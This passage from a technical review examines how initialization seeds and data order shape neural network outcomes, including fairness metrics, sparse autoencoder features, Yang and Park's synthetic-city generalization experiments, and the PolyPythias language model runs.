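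This can happen near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, where each update with learning rate η multiplies any earlier displacement by 1 − ηh. If ηh is 0.001, half of an update's effect is gone after about 700 more updates and 99.9% after about 6,900. The effect of the starting weights, the oldest influence, fades completely, and the last few epochs determine the final weights. In the lean model, by contrast, the earliest updates count most because their effects grow. A learning rate that falls to zero would damp the final movements, and the language models in the table above trained on such a schedule.

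### Why a group measure can move when accuracy does not

Ganesh and colleagues trace the variation to under-represented groups, for whom the model's predictions are less certain and change more easily. Suppose a test set of 10,000 people includes 200 from a small group whose correct label is positive, and the last few minibatches correct the model's answers for 20 of them. Overall accuracy rises by only 0.2 points, but the group's TPR rises by 10 points, and average odds changes by 5 points if nothing else changes. Gains in one group can also cancel losses in another, which leaves accuracy unchanged while the gap between the groups widens.

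The same minibatches have a negligible effect on one measure and a large effect on the other, so a study that reported only accuracy or F1 would have missed almost all of the effect of data order.

Because the latest updates matter so much, Ganesh and colleagues could make a model fairer by choosing the data order of a single epoch, with little loss in overall performance. Someone could also choose an order that makes the model less fair, even if the developer had applied a method for reducing bias. Ganesh and colleagues also suggest estimating the variation between runs from the variation between epochs of one run, which takes much less computing. This works for quantities that keep fluctuating, but it would miss differences between runs in which feature the network relies on if that were fixed in the first epoch, because every later epoch of a run would show the same feature.

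### Sparse autoencoders trained on one model

Initialization can also change what researchers find when they look inside a finished model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers often interpret these entries as concepts the model uses and call them features, in a looser sense than the one used so far. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained with different initialization seeds. For a dictionary of about 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the entries were shared between seeds.

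The autoencoders shared the same language model, layer, training data and training method, and differed only in the seed for the dictionary's starting weights. Llama's weights were the same throughout, so the 70% of features that differ reflect the autoencoders alone. A very large number of different dictionaries can apparently reconstruct the same activity about equally well. The 30% overlap applies to initialization, and a comparison with data order would need a second set of dictionaries that share their starting weights and differ only in the order of the training examples.

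## Pretraining seeds and what survives fine-tuning

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) and Sellam and colleagues (2022) each fine-tuned models from several pretraining seeds and found early evidence that the pretraining seed still matters after fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues called the underlying problem underspecification, and Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 BERT models pretrained with different seeds. Yang and Park point out that neither study isolated the cause.

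### A world of 5,175 cities

Yang and Park looked for the cause in an artificial world of 5,175 cities with known coordinates. The pretraining text consists of short statements from seven geometric tasks, such as dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728, which gives the distance between two cities. Each city appears only as an ID, so a model has to learn something like a map to predict the numbers well. Yang and Park trained a six-layer Transformer for 656,000 updates, or 12 passes through the data, and repeated the run with 278 seeds. Each seed set both the starting weights and the data order.

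They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, predicting the signed angle between two lines that each join two cities. An answer is correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true angle, so random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities are either all in the Americas or all outside them. The out-of-distribution test mixes the two groups.

A model that has placed all the cities on one map can answer the mixed questions with the method it learned from the unmixed ones. A model with two maps that don't line up can still fit the fine-tuning examples, but it will fail the test. The fine-tuning data don't favour either solution, so the model's state after pretraining can determine which one it learns.

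Always answering with the most common angle gives a score of 0.10. Models that had never seen a statement linking the two groups scored at most 0.20, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization.

| Tier | Score on mixed questions | Pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Super | 0.40 or more | 3 |
| Good | 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| Boundary | 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
| Bad | 0.205 or less | 216 |

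All 278 runs finished pretraining with losses within a 5% band, but their scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The bottom of that range is close to guessing, so the share of runs that generalized is more informative than the range itself. Of the 278 runs, 22% generalized at all and 5% scored 0.30 or more.

Pretraining loss was a poor guide to which runs generalized well. Lower loss went with somewhat better generalization (r = −0.41), but only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss scored 0.30 or more, about as many as in a random 27. To control for small differences in loss, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the seeds from the checkpoint at which each run's loss first reached 0.96. The scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and they correlated at 0.84 with the scores from the end of pretraining. The ranking was therefore largely settled by that checkpoint, which the fastest run reached after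 230,000 updates. It may have been settled much sooner, since plots of the models' internal maps differ between seeds early in pretraining and stay different.

### What the fine-tuning order adds

Yang and Park also fine-tuned some of the models repeatedly, changing only the order of the fine-tuning examples. With k fine-tuning runs per pretrained model, the share of the variance due to the pretraining seed is

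(F − 1)/(F + k − 1)

Here F is the mean square between pretrained models divided by the mean square between runs of the same model.

| | Seven chosen seeds | 43 random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning runs per model (k) | 14 | 10 |
| F | 125 | 28.9 |
| Share due to the pretraining seed | 89.9% | 73.6% |

The researchers picked the seven seeds to cover all four tiers, which exaggerates the differences between models, so the random sample's 73.6% is a fairer estimate of pretraining's share of the variance. In that sample, the standard deviation was 0.036 between pretrained models and 0.021 between fine-tuning runs of one model. The pretraining share combines the effects of starting weights and pretraining data order, and the other 26% includes residual noise as well as the effect of fine-tuning order.

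The fourteen runs for each of the seven chosen models show where the fine-tuning order matters:

| Tier | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Good | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| Boundary | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Boundary | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| Boundary | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| Bad | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Bad | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

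Only the boundary models cross the 0.205 threshold. Under the lean model, this may be because noise from data order can reverse an inherited lean only if that lean is small.

Yang and Park's method of measuring and sorting the models probably contributes too. The bad models score no better than guessing, so a new order can change their answers without changing their scores. Yang and Park also assigned each model to a tier based on a single fine-tuning run. The third boundary model had a median of 0.129 over fourteen runs, so it would usually count as bad, and it probably got its label from a favourable order. Models whose scores depend heavily on the order are more likely to end up in the boundary tier by chance, which makes that tier look more sensitive.

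### Crossing ten initializations with ten data orders

Yang and Park crossed the initializations and data orders of ten pretraining seeds, which gave 90 new pairings in addition to the ten original models. They fully pretrained each new pairing and then fine-tuned it in the usual way.

Starting weights alone did not explain why some seeds succeeded, because the same weights did not do well with other data orders. A seed's original score correlated at −0.12 with its initialization's average score under the other nine orders, and at 0.02 with its order's average score under the other nine initializations. The best original seed's initialization averaged 0.15 with other orders, and that seed's order averaged 0.18 with other initializations, both in the bad tier.

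Three of the ten original models scored 0.30 or more, but only two of the 90 new pairings did. Fourteen of the pairings (16%) scored above 0.205, compared with 22% of the original 278 runs. That difference could be due to chance, so recombining parts of ten seeds, several of them unusually good, worked no better than drawing new seeds.

Yang and Park conclude that good generalization depends on the combination of initialization and data order. The grid makes it unlikely that either seed dominates, but the evidence for an interaction is weaker than it looks.

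One reason is that ten seeds give very imprecise correlations. The 95% intervals run from about −0.70 to 0.55 for initialization and from −0.62 to 0.64 for data order. Suppose that initialization explained a share p of the variance, and that interaction and noise explained the rest. The expected correlation between a seed's own score and the average of its initialization's nine other pairings would then be

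p/√(p + (1 − p)/9)

A correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 36% of the variance, and 0.64 to about 46%. So the correlations can't rule out a main effect of a third of the variance for initialization, or nearly half for data order. Calculating the mean squares from all 100 scores would test this more precisely.

Rare successes also produce an interaction when the effects of the starting weights and the data order simply add up. Suppose the two contribute equally and independently to a run's luck, and a run succeeds only if its total luck is in the top 5.4%, the share of the 278 runs that scored 0.30 or more. Each main effect then explains only about 21% of the variance in success and the interaction about 58%, whereas each of the three would explain a third if success and failure were equally likely. A success usually needs luck in both the weights and the order, so replacing either one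 tends to make the run fail.

Yang and Park also point to the two best new pairings, which scored 0.36 and 0.35. Because each beat the original scores of both seeds it came from, they infer that neither component alone can explain the result. But the same result can occur when the effects of weights and order simply add. If one seed happens to have good starting weights and a poor order, and another has the reverse, both get middling scores, and combining the good weights with the good order beats both.

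The most serious limitation is that the grid, like the BERT grid, has only one pretraining run per pairing of initialization and data order, so it can't separate interaction from noise. Going by the 43 random seeds, fine-tuning accounts for about a quarter of the variance between single scores, but it is unknown how much a score would change if the same pairing were pretrained again. If pretraining on the city statements is as unstable as training the image classifiers in the previous section, the grid would show much the same weak main effects and scattered scores even if no initialization suited any particular order.

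Retraining the ten original pairings with one weight slightly altered would distinguish these explanations. If the pairing determines the outcome, the new scores should correlate with the old ones at about 0.7, which is roughly the highest correlation that fine-tuning noise allows when the fine-tuning order also changes. If instability determines the outcome, the correlation should be near zero.

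### The difference lies in the learned representation

The difference between good and bad pretraining runs, whatever its cause, is present in the models' internal activity before fine-tuning starts. Yang and Park tested this by changing that activity directly.

The researchers first gave models the correct map by converting each city's true coordinates into a vector and adding it to the model's internal activity wherever the city appeared, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The average score on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Models given shuffled coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong location, stayed at 0.17. A correct map is therefore enough for good generalization, although these models read the map from the added vectors instead of learning one.

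Yang and Park then copied a learned map from one model to another. They trained a bad model on ordinary pretraining text while also training its fifth-layer activity to resemble that of a super model, and they continued this matching during fine-tuning. Two bad models improved from 0.10 and 0.07 to 0.28 and 0.27. When the same two models were instead trained to imitate the super model's next-token predictions, both scored 0.07. They also repeated the copying with 274 different teachers and a single bad model, and better teachers generally produced better results (r = 0.70). For this comparison, they scored each teacher after fine-tuning that limited changes to its internal activity.

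Fine-tuning can also damage what a model inherits. One bad model was given a good map and then fine-tuned normally, without the pull. Its score reached 0.20 before falling back to 0.13. Across 276 of the original models, those whose weights changed most during fine-tuning tended to generalize worst (r = −0.40). Yang and Park suggest that models with poor maps fit the new task by reshaping those maps, and their experiments support this. When they limited how fast the fifth layer's activity could change during fine-tuning, models with poor maps often failed to learn even the unmixed questions, while models with good maps still learned the task.

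The copying also worked in real language models. Pythia is a family of openly released language models that includes ten pretraining runs with different seeds at each of several sizes. Yang and Park fine-tuned the versions with 160 million and 410 million parameters on facts about invented people, such as which city each lives in and which country that city is in. They then tested whether each model could name the country of people for whom it had seen only the separate facts. Across the ten seeds, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger one.

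The weakest 160-million-parameter seed scored 0.222 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.403 when the researchers pulled a late layer's activity towards that of a stronger "teacher" seed. Pulling the same layer towards the weak model's own original activity gave 0.256, so most of the gain came from the teacher. In the larger model, the researchers pulled each of two weak seeds towards each of two teachers, and this beat the control in 22 of 24 settings when they used late layers. Using earlier layers added little or nothing.

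One of the two larger teachers had scored only 0.30 with ordinary fine-tuning, about as low as the weakest seed. Yang and Park had chosen the teachers by their scores under restricted fine-tuning, where this one did best. Whether a pretraining seed is lucky therefore depends partly on the fine-tuning method.

### Language models that change one seed at a time

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run trained on about 300 billion tokens of English text, roughly one pass through the dataset. In the main set of runs, the seed changed the starting weights and the data order together.

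Van der Wal and colleagues found that pretraining was largely stable across seeds. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar, and so were the linguistic properties they could read from the models' internal activity. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and they had sudden spikes in training loss and poor final performance. Answers to individual questions varied more than overall accuracy. On multiple-choice tests, agreement between a model and the seed-0 model of the same size settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

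Predictions on ordinary text varied less between seeds. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tracked the probabilities that language models, including the PolyPythias, gave to words in tens of thousands of sentences, and compared them with simple statistics such as word frequency. The curves for different seeds nearly coincided. This is compatible with Yang and Park's lottery, since their bad models had the same most likely next token as the super model 81% of the time.

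Van der Wal and colleagues also released six 160-million-parameter models that separate the two sources of variation. Three differ from the original model only in the data seed and three only in the weight seed, according to the notes in the *PolyPythias* collection from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia. Their paper lists these models but analyses only the runs in which both seeds change.

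The training program uses the data seed to shuffle whole documents, then packs them into sequences of 2,049 tokens. A new seed therefore changes which documents share a sequence as well as their order, so Van der Wal and colleagues call this source of variation "batch composition" instead of data order.

The six models alone can't reveal an interaction, because each changes only one seed. If seed numbers mean the same thing throughout the collection, however, the ordinary run with seed 1 has both the weights of the first weight-only model and the data of the first data-only model. Together with the original, these three models form a complete two-by-two grid, and seeds 2 and 3 give two more. For any measure Y, the interaction contrast for seed k would be

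Y(0,0) − Y(0,k) − Y(k,0) + Y(k,k)

where the first number is the weight seed and the second is the data seed. Three such contrasts, all sharing the original model, would give only a rough estimate and would still include the residual noise. But anyone could compute them without any new pretraining, for example after fine-tuning each model on Yang and Park's task about invented people.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used the separated models to study which kinds of text move a model towards its final weights. They define the influence of the minibatch at update t as

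‖θ* − θ_t‖² − ‖θ* − θ_(t+1)‖²

where θ_t stands for the weights before the update and θ* for the weights at the end of pretraining. The influence is positive if the update brings the model closer to its final weights. The researchers estimated each example's part in this from saved checkpoints, then tracked which subjects appeared most often among the examples with the highest and lowest influence.

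These patterns were nearly the same in every run when only the starting weights differed. They varied somewhat more when only the data order differed, though the broad pattern persisted. Nishida and colleagues conclude that data order may have a somewhat larger effect than initialization. But the extra variation comes mainly from one run, seed 3, whose least influential examples had a different mix of subjects, and they report no statistical test of the difference.

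The method could also make data order look more important than it is. Nishida and colleagues measured influence on examples sampled from each model's own training stream. Models that differ only in their initial weights share the same stream, while models with different data seeds see different examples at any given point. For each interval between checkpoints, the lowest 5% contains only about 130 examples, so a new sample could shift the mix of subjects by a few percentage points even if the models learned the same way. Averaging over ten intervals reduces this noise but does not remove it. Scoring all the models on the same examples would show how much of the difference remains.
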